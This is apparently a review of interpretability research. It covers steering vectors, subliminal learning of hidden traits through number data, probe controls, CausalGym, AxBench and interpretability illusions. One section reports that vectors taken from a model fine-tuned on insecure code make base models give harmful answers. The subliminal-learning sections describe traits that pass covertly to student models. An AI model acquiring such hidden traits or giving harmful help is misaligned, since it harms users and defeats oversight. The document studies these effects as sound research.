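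When they then removed the teacher vector while the teacher was writing its numbers, students hardly acquired the trait. When they steered a model with the teacher vector instead of giving it instructions, its numbers transmitted the trait. In the finished student, resetting the activation's position along the student vector to its value in the original model removed more than half of the preference.

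These are good tests because they cover both how the data is written and the resulting behaviour. But a single vector explains only part of the effect. For Qwen2.5-7B, adding the student vector to the original model did not fully reproduce the student's preference for cats. The teacher vector also leaves out much of what the instructions do. When Blank and colleagues added it at one token, it closed 32% of the gap between how well the model predicted the teacher's numbers with and without the instructions.

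The theory makes useful predictions. Across 16 animals, the traits that students acquired tended to be those that steering could produce in the original model, with a correlation of 0.75. The theory may also explain why the student must start as the same model as the teacher, since another model would have different directions. A Qwen2.5-7B student named cats 68% of the time after training on numbers from a teacher of the same size, up from 2% before. Qwen students of other sizes gained less than one percentage point from the same numbers.

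### Optimisers, rank and context

Whether subliminal learning occurs also depends on the optimiser used to train the student. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam also scales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients, so that a few very large gradients cannot dominate. In experiments by Blank and colleagues, the student picked up the love of cats when trained with Adam but not with plain gradient descent, even when both reached a similar training loss.

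They found that the teacher's numbers produce a weak but consistent push along the teacher vector. Under plain gradient descent, a small group of LoRA parameters with huge gradients overwhelms it. Freezing the 10% of parameters with the largest gradients and giving the rest a common step size was enough to make subliminal learning work. They cannot fully explain the effect, and they could not replicate another team's success with plain gradient descent under different settings.

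Full fine-tuning did not raise the preference above its original level in any of the three models tested. In a broader experiment, where teachers were steered directly instead of instructed, full fine-tuning did move students towards the teacher's vector, but less consistently than LoRA did.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also found that subliminal learning disappears under full fine-tuning. With LoRA, it was strongest at intermediate ranks. In one set of experiments, students mentioned wolves in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256, compared with 9% before training. The effect also depended on the default instructions, which begin by telling the model that it is Qwen. Without them, the rank-32 figure fell to 13%.

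Nief and colleagues next switched LoRA on and off at individual tokens. For cats and eagles, most of the effect remained when LoRA was on only at the word "Qwen" in the instructions, and little remained when it was on everywhere except that word. What LoRA added therefore varied by token. But when they copied the resulting activations into other positions in an unmodified model, that model usually showed the preference too. LoRA seems to have learned a signal that generally works at other positions, along with a condition for producing it, and a steering vector captures only the signal.

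### Carrying misbehaviour back to the original model

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether an activation difference could reproduce this effect in the original model. They gave the same 6,000 programming requests to the original model and a version fine-tuned on insecure code. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences. They then added this average to the original model's activations at a few layers while it read the prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its reply.

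On one set of harmful requests, Qwen3.5-27B gave coherent harmful answers 0% of the time before any change, 20% after fine-tuning and 23% with the vector. On another set, the figures were 0%, 29% and 35%. A vector from a model fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the harmful answers were not just a result of disturbing the activations.

The vector did not simply reproduce the effect of fine-tuning, though. On the first set of requests, fine-tuning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers from 2.2% to 0.6%, but the vector from the fine-tuned model raised it to 20.5%. Cao and colleagues also had to scale up the vector. In a test of several strengths on Qwen3.5-27B, the model gave harmful answers to only 0.3% of requests when they added the vector at its measured size. Multiplying the vector by 2.5 raised this to 37%, and multiplying it by 5 made the model write mostly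 nonsense. At least when added at these few layers and tokens, the average change that training made does not account for the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

The tests also measure something narrower than emergent misalignment. They consist of direct requests for harmful help, so they mainly detect whether a model has stopped refusing. Cao and colleagues note that earlier work distinguished emergent misalignment from a loss of refusals, because a misaligned model may still refuse such requests while giving disturbing answers to open-ended questions.

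An average difference can contain anything that changed, including subject matter and writing style. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) raises this problem for a related vector, computed from aligned and misaligned responses. The paper uses the vector to trace computations but doesn't treat it as a measure of misalignment.

### Why narrow training leaves a constant trace

Number lists from a cat lover and files of insecure code are unusually uniform training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this uniformity produces the constant vector. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always representing baking, even when the text is about something else.

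"Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences" compared the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with those of their original models on the first five tokens of unrelated web pages. Adding the average difference to a fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its training data. An AI agent that saw such text, along with words associated with the difference, identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many prompts.

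To test their explanation, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along this direction with the original model's. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested. In two of them, it improved predictions on ordinary text, as we would expect if the constant vector were a form of overfitting. Mixing in just one unrelated document for every ten training examples weakened the trace considerably, although some models then learned the intended material less well. The researchers found little or no trace in models trained broadly for chat.

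Much of the evidence for hidden steering vectors may therefore come from the kind of training most likely to produce them. A model fine-tuned on varied data may not have changed in the same way.

### What the vector describes

Constant vectors can also reproduce much of what models gain from reinforcement learning on more varied tasks. In the most detailed comparison, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) fitted vectors to imitate image generators that reinforcement learning had improved. The vectors differed between layers and stages of image generation, but were the same for every prompt. In six models, the vectors recovered 90–96% of the improvement.

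Meral and colleagues studied a model that reinforcement learning had taught to write requested words legibly in its pictures. Adding the average change in activations to the original model recovered only 22% of the improvement, while the fitted vectors recovered 94%. When they removed the fitted vectors' component along the average change, 96% of the vectors' benefit remained. So a vector can reproduce almost all of the improvement from training while depending little on the average change that training made.

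The fitted vectors seem to work through the same mechanism as the training, even though they do not match its average effect. Image generation in this model depends on attention from the image to the prompt. When Meral and colleagues made the image attend to the original model's version of the prompt, most of the improvement disappeared in both the steered model and the trained one.

Results like these justify saying that, on the tasks tested, adding a certain vector to the original model has nearly the same effect as the fine-tuning. This compact description helps researchers compare fine-tuned models, predict which traits a student model will acquire, and find where in the network a change takes effect.

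These results do not show that the original model already used the vector as a variable. In the clearest counterexample, Blank and colleagues steered a teacher with random vectors and found that students learned those directions too. A random vector is very unlikely to be a variable in the model's ordinary computation, yet fine-tuning installed it. A vector can produce a recognisable trait only if the model already responds to it in the right way, but a model can respond that way without using the vector in its ordinary computation.

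Many different vectors can also produce the same behaviour. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors to imitate language models improved by reinforcement learning. After training one set, they trained another that had to be perpendicular to it in every layer, and so on. On a science test with a small model, the first set scored 67.5% and the eighth still scored 62.0%. Since eight different sets worked, a vector's success doesn't prove that its direction is the variable the model uses.

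### Where a constant is not enough

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that steering may fail on many prompts because a constant vector is too simple to approximate the change required. There is a mathematical reason to expect this, since Adila and colleagues found that matching a weight update usually takes a shift that depends on the activation.

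Constant vectors only partly reproduce the effect of teaching an image generator to draw a new person. When Meral and colleagues used them to imitate models fine-tuned on six fictional people, the vectors recovered 68–83% of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered more. When the fine-tuning was reinforcement learning, the same-size LoRA had no clear advantage over the vectors in any model tested. One explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a generator can already draw, while an unfamiliar face requires new information about how features fit together.

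A steering vector does not explain every case of subliminal learning. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, a student trained on three of its teacher's outputs that do not correspond to any digit can reach over 50% accuracy. When Blank and colleagues let the student change only its biases, which amounts to adding a constant vector in each layer, accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected by chance.

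Cai and colleagues found that adding one vector per layer to a language model recovered more than 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning on most tasks. But the vectors did much worse at imitating teachers that had not been trained by reinforcement learning, and some runs collapsed entirely. They also did poorly when added near the output, where LoRA still worked well. A vector added early can have different effects in different contexts because it passes through many more layers than one added late.

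To test this explanation, they let the strength of the late vectors vary with each token's activation, and performance improved at all four layers they tried. A control with the same number of parameters but a constant strength did not produce the same improvement, so the strength had needed to vary with the text.

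## What did the dispute over probes teach about trained instruments?

When a trained vector changes a model's behaviour, the cause may be something the model already represented or something the vector's training added. Years earlier, researchers faced the same uncertainty about probes, the small classifiers that predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. If a probe predicts well, the model may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned to work them out from other information in the activations. Attempts to separate these possibilities produced many of the controls researchers now use on trained interventions.

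### Memorising random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested how much a probe can learn when the activations don't encode the labels it is trained to predict. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For a control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45, so "cat" might count as an adverb in every sentence. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to encode these labels, so a probe could get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

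A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activation's numbers, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The larger probe was barely more accurate on real parts of speech but far better at memorising, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by just 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, hardly helped.

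The control can also reverse a conclusion about the model. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were less selective there (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which helps a probe that memorises the usual part of speech for each word.

### The case for the most accurate probe

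Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite policy: researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. They define the goal of probing as measuring mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about a word's label T before anyone looks at the activation R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) exactly, but any probe's average error sets an upper limit on it, and a better probe sets a tighter limit. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits and a probe on BERT's activations put H(T | R) at no more than 0.23 bits, so the activations supply at least 3.38 bits of information about the label. A weaker probe would have underestimated this information. On this view, there is no difference between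 a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the answer, because a probe can only learn to predict from information in its input.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere. The best solution is therefore a lookup table, and a researcher who maximises selectivity will choose probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

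They point out an awkward consequence of their own definition. BERT almost certainly produces different activations for every sentence, so in principle someone could recover the sentence from its activations. The activations must then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and we know this without training a probe. In practice, BERT's activations gave better results than fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector regardless of context, in only five of eleven languages. BERT's activations cannot contain less information about a word than a fixed vector for that word, so the results in the other six languages must reflect how hard the information was to extract from limited data.

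Pimentel and colleagues therefore conclude that future work should study ease of extraction, which they did not try to define. This brings them closer to their opponents than their slogan that bigger probes are better suggests. Ease of extraction is also more useful to study for anyone who wants to understand a model, because the model's later layers can only use information in a form they can process. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring it by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to learn the probe. Random labels take many bits to transmit, even when a probe eventually memorises them.

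Random labels are not a perfect control either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model itself for the label, with no separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although another test had suggested that it learned the least on its own. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels. Activations identify words very well, so the frozen model can also help memorise the labels. Researchers still use the control, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

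### Information that a model contains but does not use

Even a selective or very accurate probe can't show that the model uses the property it predicts. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from BERT's activations and measuring whether BERT became worse at predicting words. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new classifiers until no linear classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

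The table gives their results, in per cent, for four of the six properties they studied. BERT's input included the words it had to predict, so its accuracy starts high.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, unedited | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
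| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase far more accurately than guessing, which is right 59% of the time, but removing that information did no damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six cases are too few to establish a general rule.

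The drop to 7.1% for grammatical relations is weak evidence that BERT uses that information, because the procedure deleted 738 of the model's 768 directions, and deleting that many at random was nearly as destructive. The result for parts of speech is much better evidence of use, since deleting random directions there did little harm.

Elazar and colleagues also worried that they might have removed other properties correlated with the target. To check, they gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its final word-prediction step. Accuracy recovered fully for four of the six properties and almost fully for a more detailed set of parts of speech, but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations. This mostly supports their interpretation, but they acknowledge that retraining could also have repaired damage to other properties.

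The result for phrases also doesn't show that BERT never uses them, because it may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last. When BERT predicted hidden words, as in its original training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. The effect is small, but it is in the direction we would expect if the information had some use.

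### CausalGym and the return of the control task

Intervening on activations answers one objection to probes, because it tests the model's behaviour. But if we train the intervention, we again have to ask what the training contributed. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, applied the control task to interventions. They compared seven ways of finding a direction on 29 English grammar tasks, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

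Each task consists of pairs of sentence openings that differ in one feature. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". The test is an interchange intervention, which swaps the model's activations along a single direction between the two openings. If that direction encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, the swap should make the model prefer the other verb. Each method that learns from examples was trained on 400 pairs and tested on a separate 100.

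Arora and colleagues measure the effect by the log odds-ratio. Suppose the model initially gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and "are" 0.1, so the odds are 6 to 1 in favour of "is". After the swap, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of "are". The odds have shifted by a factor of 6 × 4 = 24, and the natural logarithm of 24 is about 3.2. A score of zero means the swap did not change the odds. The overall score is the average across layers of the score at each layer's most effective token position.

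Distributed alignment search trains a direction for its effect on the output, whereas a probe's direction comes from telling the two kinds of sentence apart. For the control tasks, Arora and colleagues kept the sentences and replaced the correct continuations with arbitrary words. In a task on gender, "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". No model has a mechanism that makes the gender of a name decide between these words. Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task. These are the averages for the largest model:

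| Source of the direction | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Clustering into two groups | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| First principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random vector | 0.01 | 0.02 |

On the real tasks, distributed alignment search has by far the largest effect. Its effect of 9.95 multiplies the odds by about 21,000, compared with 31 for the probe. Subtracting the control removes roughly three quarters of that effect and leaves the method less selective than both the probe and the difference of means. It was the most selective method only in the three smallest models, which have up to 70 million parameters. The probe's selectivity can exceed its effect because it sometimes pushed the arbitrary words slightly the wrong way, and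 subtracting a negative number raises the score.

Arora and colleagues conclude that much of the trained method's advantage comes from its access to the model's output. Their results support this, but do not show that the direction it found on the real task was wrong. Training can find a mechanism that already exists in the model, but it can also build a new route if there is none. A probe cannot build one, because its training never involves the words "dog" and "give". Subtracting the control score therefore penalises a method for what it could do on a different task. Pimentel and colleagues raised a similar objection to penalising probes that memorise well.

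Some findings stay the same when the method changes. Arora and colleagues traced how Pythia-1b learns that "no athlete" permits a later "any", while "the athlete" calls for "some". Probes and distributed alignment search largely agreed on which tokens mattered in each layer, although the latter's trained directions had larger effects throughout. Those directions had some effect even before the model was trained. Agreement between the two methods about where information travels is a better reason to believe a result than the size of a trained effect alone.

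### Changing one property and leaving the rest alone

An intervention meant to change a subject's grammatical number might leave the old number partly in place or change other properties as well. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of failure in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. Completeness is the degree to which the intended property changes, and selectivity is the degree to which other properties stay as they were. Control-task studies use "selectivity" in a different sense.

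The experiment used sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. An intervention on BERT should change the subject from singular to plural without changing the grammatical number of "keys". The experiment checked the result with two further probes, trained on separate data.

Suppose that after the intervention the first of these probes gives "plural subject" a probability of 0.9. The target was 1, so completeness is 0.9. Suppose also that the probability of "plural" for the other noun falls from 0.9 to 0.6. This drop of 0.3 is a third of the largest possible change, 0.9, so selectivity is 0.67. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, here 0.77. The harmonic mean is low whenever either score is low, so a method cannot score well by changing nothing or by changing everything.

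| Intervention in BERT's last layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the activation across linear classifiers' boundaries (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Take a gradient step that changes a probe's verdict (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Delete the linear classifiers' directions (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

These figures use the settings that gave each method its highest reliability. Gradient-based methods, which can follow curved boundaries, were the most reliable in the first nine layers, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three.

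The poor score for deletion matters for amnesic probing, which uses the same procedure. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but reverses the property instead of trying to erase it, so the classifiers cannot explain the difference in scores. Canby and colleagues point out that English has sentences with plural subjects but none whose subject has no number. An erased activation therefore corresponds to no possible input. The probes used to score the result had not been trained on such activations, so some of the low score may be measurement error.

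The framework's main weakness is that it depends on further probes, so it tests one trained instrument with another. Canby and colleagues reduced this problem by training the judging probes on data in which the two nouns' grammatical numbers were unrelated, so that neither probe could use one as a clue to the other. They also compared the scores with BERT's behaviour. Interventions that scored as more reliable were generally better at making BERT choose the wrong verb, as we would expect if BERT uses the subject's number and the scores measure real changes to it.

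### Intervening without a probe

In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) removed the probe from the intervention but kept it in the evaluation. They were concerned that a probe's boundary between singular and plural may differ from the one the model uses. Their method instead follows the gradient of a simpler quantity, the model's score for the desired word minus its score for the original one. It uses the difference because raising only the score for "are" might raise the score for "is" even more.

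On the agreement sentences that Canby and colleagues had used, its reliability was 0.87 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.89 in Pythia-70M. The best earlier method in their comparison reached 0.77 and 0.61. It also did well on most of the CausalGym tasks they tried. But on one task about the gaps that "who" leaves in a sentence, it scored 0.63 in Llama, while the FGSM method scored 0.96.

Some high scores are less impressive than they look. In CausalGym, interventions were supposed to leave the type of the most recent preposition unchanged. On one task about reflexive pronouns, all four methods achieved perfect selectivity in both models, so the measure could not distinguish a precise intervention from a crude one.

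The method also has a more basic limitation. In the last layer, where Khorasani and colleagues normally intervened, the gradient is the model's output vector for "are" minus its output vector for "is", regardless of the sentence or whether the model represents the number of the subject. The same calculation would make "give" more likely than "dog". Doing without a probe makes this a good way to control the next word, but we learn little from its success about how the model arrived at the original word.

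### Directions for detecting and directions for steering

The results so far concern single words. *AxBench*, the comparison of ways to steer two Gemma models, also measured detection, using longer texts and 500 concepts with 144 training examples each. For detection, Wu and colleagues report how often a direction ranks a text that contains the concept above one that does not, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, a language model scored each response from 0 to 2 on including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that ignores the instruction gets zero even if it is fluent and includes the concept.

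| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The first three methods are statistically indistinguishable at detection, but their steering scores differ by a factor of more than five. The two sparse autoencoder rows are particularly comparable because their directions come from the same set. Choosing the feature that best detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

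Suppose, for example, that a model represents a concept by adding (1, 0) to its activations, and that an unrelated property adds varying amounts of (1, 1). The first number alone detects the concept poorly because the unrelated property changes it too. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the unrelated property and detects the concept perfectly, so the best direction for detection is (1, −1). But (1, −1) equals 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1), so adding it to an activation adds the concept twice and also reduces the unrelated property. The difference of means gives (1, 0), which steers without changing the unrelated property but detects the concept less well.

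Linear discriminant analysis corrects for shared variation in this way, and in CausalGym its directions had barely more effect than random ones. But it had only 400 examples and may have estimated that variation badly. The probe beat the difference of means in CausalGym but lost to it in *AxBench*. CausalGym swaps a measured value at one token, while *AxBench* adds a vector throughout a long response. These are evidently different tests, and a direction that suits one may not suit the other.

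The separation between detecting and steering still holds, but the low score for the vector trained only to steer seems to result from the set-up. Wu and colleagues fixed the length of the other learned directions but left this vector's length free, because they found it hard to steer with at a fixed length. Trained vectors did much better in the 2026 experiments by Xu and colleagues, far outperforming a difference-of-means vector on Gemma's personality test. In *AxBench*, even ReFT-r1, which is trained for both detection and steering, scored well below prompting (0.894) and LoReFT (0.741).

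### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many parts of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some matches were bound to appear by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

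The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical claim and test it against a null hypothesis. A researcher applies the whole method to the trained model and records a score, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher then makes B randomised versions of the model, applies the same method to each, including any training, and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

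If three of 100 randomised versions match the real model's score, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, p is about 0.01. A low p means the method would rarely score so well if the model's particular weights did not matter.

The choice of comparison can change a conclusion. The paper trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT's activations. The probes clearly beat random guessing in every layer. But probes trained on randomised copies of BERT also beat it, and the real model's advantage over the copies was not statistically significant in any layer. That advantage grew in later layers, and the test used only 1,000 sentences, so BERT may still have had a small real advantage. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than their randomised counterparts.

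Random networks do well because the words carry so much of the answer, and random layers do not destroy all of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this with a probe that predicts the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160m. The input vectors for the place names explained about 45% of the variation in location. When the paper randomised every layer but kept those vectors, the probe still explained about 38% at the end. The trained layers did slightly better than the input vectors and, by the last layers, clearly better than the random ones. The model's layers add geographical structure, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

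Different null hypotheses suit different questions. Randomising all the weights tests whether training mattered at all, and randomising one block of layers tests whether that block mattered. Shuffling the labels, much as Hewitt and Liang did when they assigned words random parts of speech, tests what the method can achieve when there is no real pattern to find. This last test is often the most relevant for a trained intervention. The effect of 9.95 in CausalGym is far above zero, but much closer to the effect of roughly 7.5 that the same training produced with arbitrary words.

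According to the paper, many improvements so far, including restricted probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. This is its response to the objection that researchers should simply invent better methods. It also notes that most of these tests take little compute because they do not require retraining the language model.

Beating a random network is still, in the paper's words, "a low bar". Two incompatible explanations can both pass this test. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Someone who switches off B finds that A alone produces every correct answer, and someone who switches off A finds the same for B. Each could report an explanation as complete even though it leaves out half the mechanism, and neither explanation is simpler than the other. To find the mistake,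 a researcher has to set each unit to 1 in turn while the input is 0. The output changes to 1 both times, which shows that the network uses both units.

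## Can an intervention work and still misdescribe the mechanism?

An interchange intervention can change a network's output exactly as a hypothesis predicts, but through a mechanism the network does not normally use. The same can happen with a trained steering vector or a ReFT edit, which are less constrained. Most of the debate has been about interchange interventions, though, because distributed alignment search is supposed to show how the original model works.

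### The right answer by the wrong route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a simple example of a network that copies its input, a number x, to its output. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x. The network multiplies these by 0, 2 and 1 respectively and adds the results to get x.

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first unit also holds x, but it is disconnected. Its output weight is zero, so changing the unit cannot affect the output. The second unit is dormant. It is zero for every input, but changing it would change the output.

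Now suppose we swap from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which mixes the first two units equally. The source activation (5, 0, 5) measures 5/√2 along this direction and the base activation (1, 0, 1) measures 1/√2. The swap adds the difference, 4/√2, times the direction:

(1, 0, 1) + (4/√2) × (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, as we would expect if we had swapped the signal, but the third unit still holds 1. The intervention gives the expected output for every pair of inputs, so the direction would have perfect interchange-intervention accuracy.

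Neither of the first two units could do this alone. Swapping only the first gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1. Swapping only the second changes nothing, because it is zero in both activations. In the combined direction, the first unit, which is disconnected, supplies the difference between the inputs, and the second, which is dormant, turns that difference into a change in the output.

### A misleading direction in GPT-2

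Feed-forward networks in transformers allow many such combinations. In the smallest GPT-2, each one expands its input to 3,072 numbers and then projects them down to 768, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 directions are disconnected.

Makelov and colleagues tested this model on unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the next word after "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to" should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to the residual stream that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers read the signal and copy the other name. The feed-forward network in layer 8 sits between these two groups and contributes almost nothing.

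They used distributed alignment search to train one direction for this signal inside the feed-forward network and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, and how often the model then chose the wrong name. A reduction of 100% means the model no longer prefers the correct name on average, and a larger reduction means it prefers the wrong one on average.

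| What the swap replaced | Reduction in preference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the feed-forward network | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
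| The whole residual-stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The feed-forward direction behaves much like the misleading direction in the toy network. It loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so the "disconnected" part here is the part not read by three heads known to read the signal. The residual-stream direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 to the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the names.

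Overfitting cannot explain the feed-forward result, since the test sentences used new names, places and wording. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the feed-forward network's weights with random ones, which cannot have learned anything about names, training found a direction with an even stronger effect. The information enters the layer from the residual stream, and training finds a direction that turns it into a change in the output. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to exist in any feed-forward network that lies between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it.

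### Editing a fact where the model does not store it

The same study trained directions to change single facts in GPT-2 XL, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" might end with "Rome" instead of "Paris". These swaps often succeeded, but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part of the direction.

Makelov and colleagues then compared such interventions with ROME, a method that edits a fact by adding a rank-one update to a feed-forward weight matrix. In layers 20 to 35, an intervention along one direction closely matched ROME's edits and depended almost entirely on its disconnected part. This may explain why other researchers had found that ROME works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

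They point out that someone who only wants to change a fact has no reason to object if the edit works through a mechanism the model didn't use before. But a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact. The same caution applies to LoRA, which at rank one makes the same kind of change to a weight matrix.

### The reply from the method's developers

Several of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They first show that in the toy network, even the obviously correct direction, (0, 0, 1), fails the test that removes a direction's disconnected part.

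Any change proportional to (0, −1, 2) leaves the output the same, because the output weights are (0, 2, 1) and −1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 0. The correct direction is therefore the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues swap from 5 into 1 using only the remaining part, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so this test also classifies the unit that carries the signal as an illusion.

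The output of 1.8 depends on the length of the remaining part, which Makelov and colleagues' code rescales to one. Rescaling gives the activation (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the correct direction passes, contrary to a footnote in the reply saying that rescaling would make the problem worse. But the misleading direction also passes, because removing the disconnected part from either direction leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, both directions fail, with outputs of 1.8 and 2.6. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test cannot identify the correct direction in this network, though for a slightly different reason from the one they give.

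They also question whether the toy network has only one correct description. We can divide its output into three contributions:

- x from the supposedly misleading direction, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0)
- −x from the direction (1/√2, −1/√2, 0)
- x from the third unit

These three contributions add up to x. Mathematically, we can say equally well that the third unit carries the signal while the first two contributions cancel, or that the misleading direction carries it while the other two cancel.

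Makelov and colleagues concede this for the toy network but not for GPT-2. In GPT-2, the second kind of description would require strong signals to cancel almost exactly inside a feed-forward network, and probably inside every feed-forward network along the path. They think this is unlikely, and their result with random weights is a good reason to agree.

### How strong was the effect in GPT-2?

The reply also argues that the misleading direction in GPT-2 was too weak to mislead anyone. It made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, and GPT-2 normally gets 91.6% of these sentences right. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the direction they found worked in about 4% of cases in the feed-forward network and 70% in the residual stream. They would treat 4% as a failure to find anything, so their usual standard would have led them to the residual stream, which is the correct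 location.

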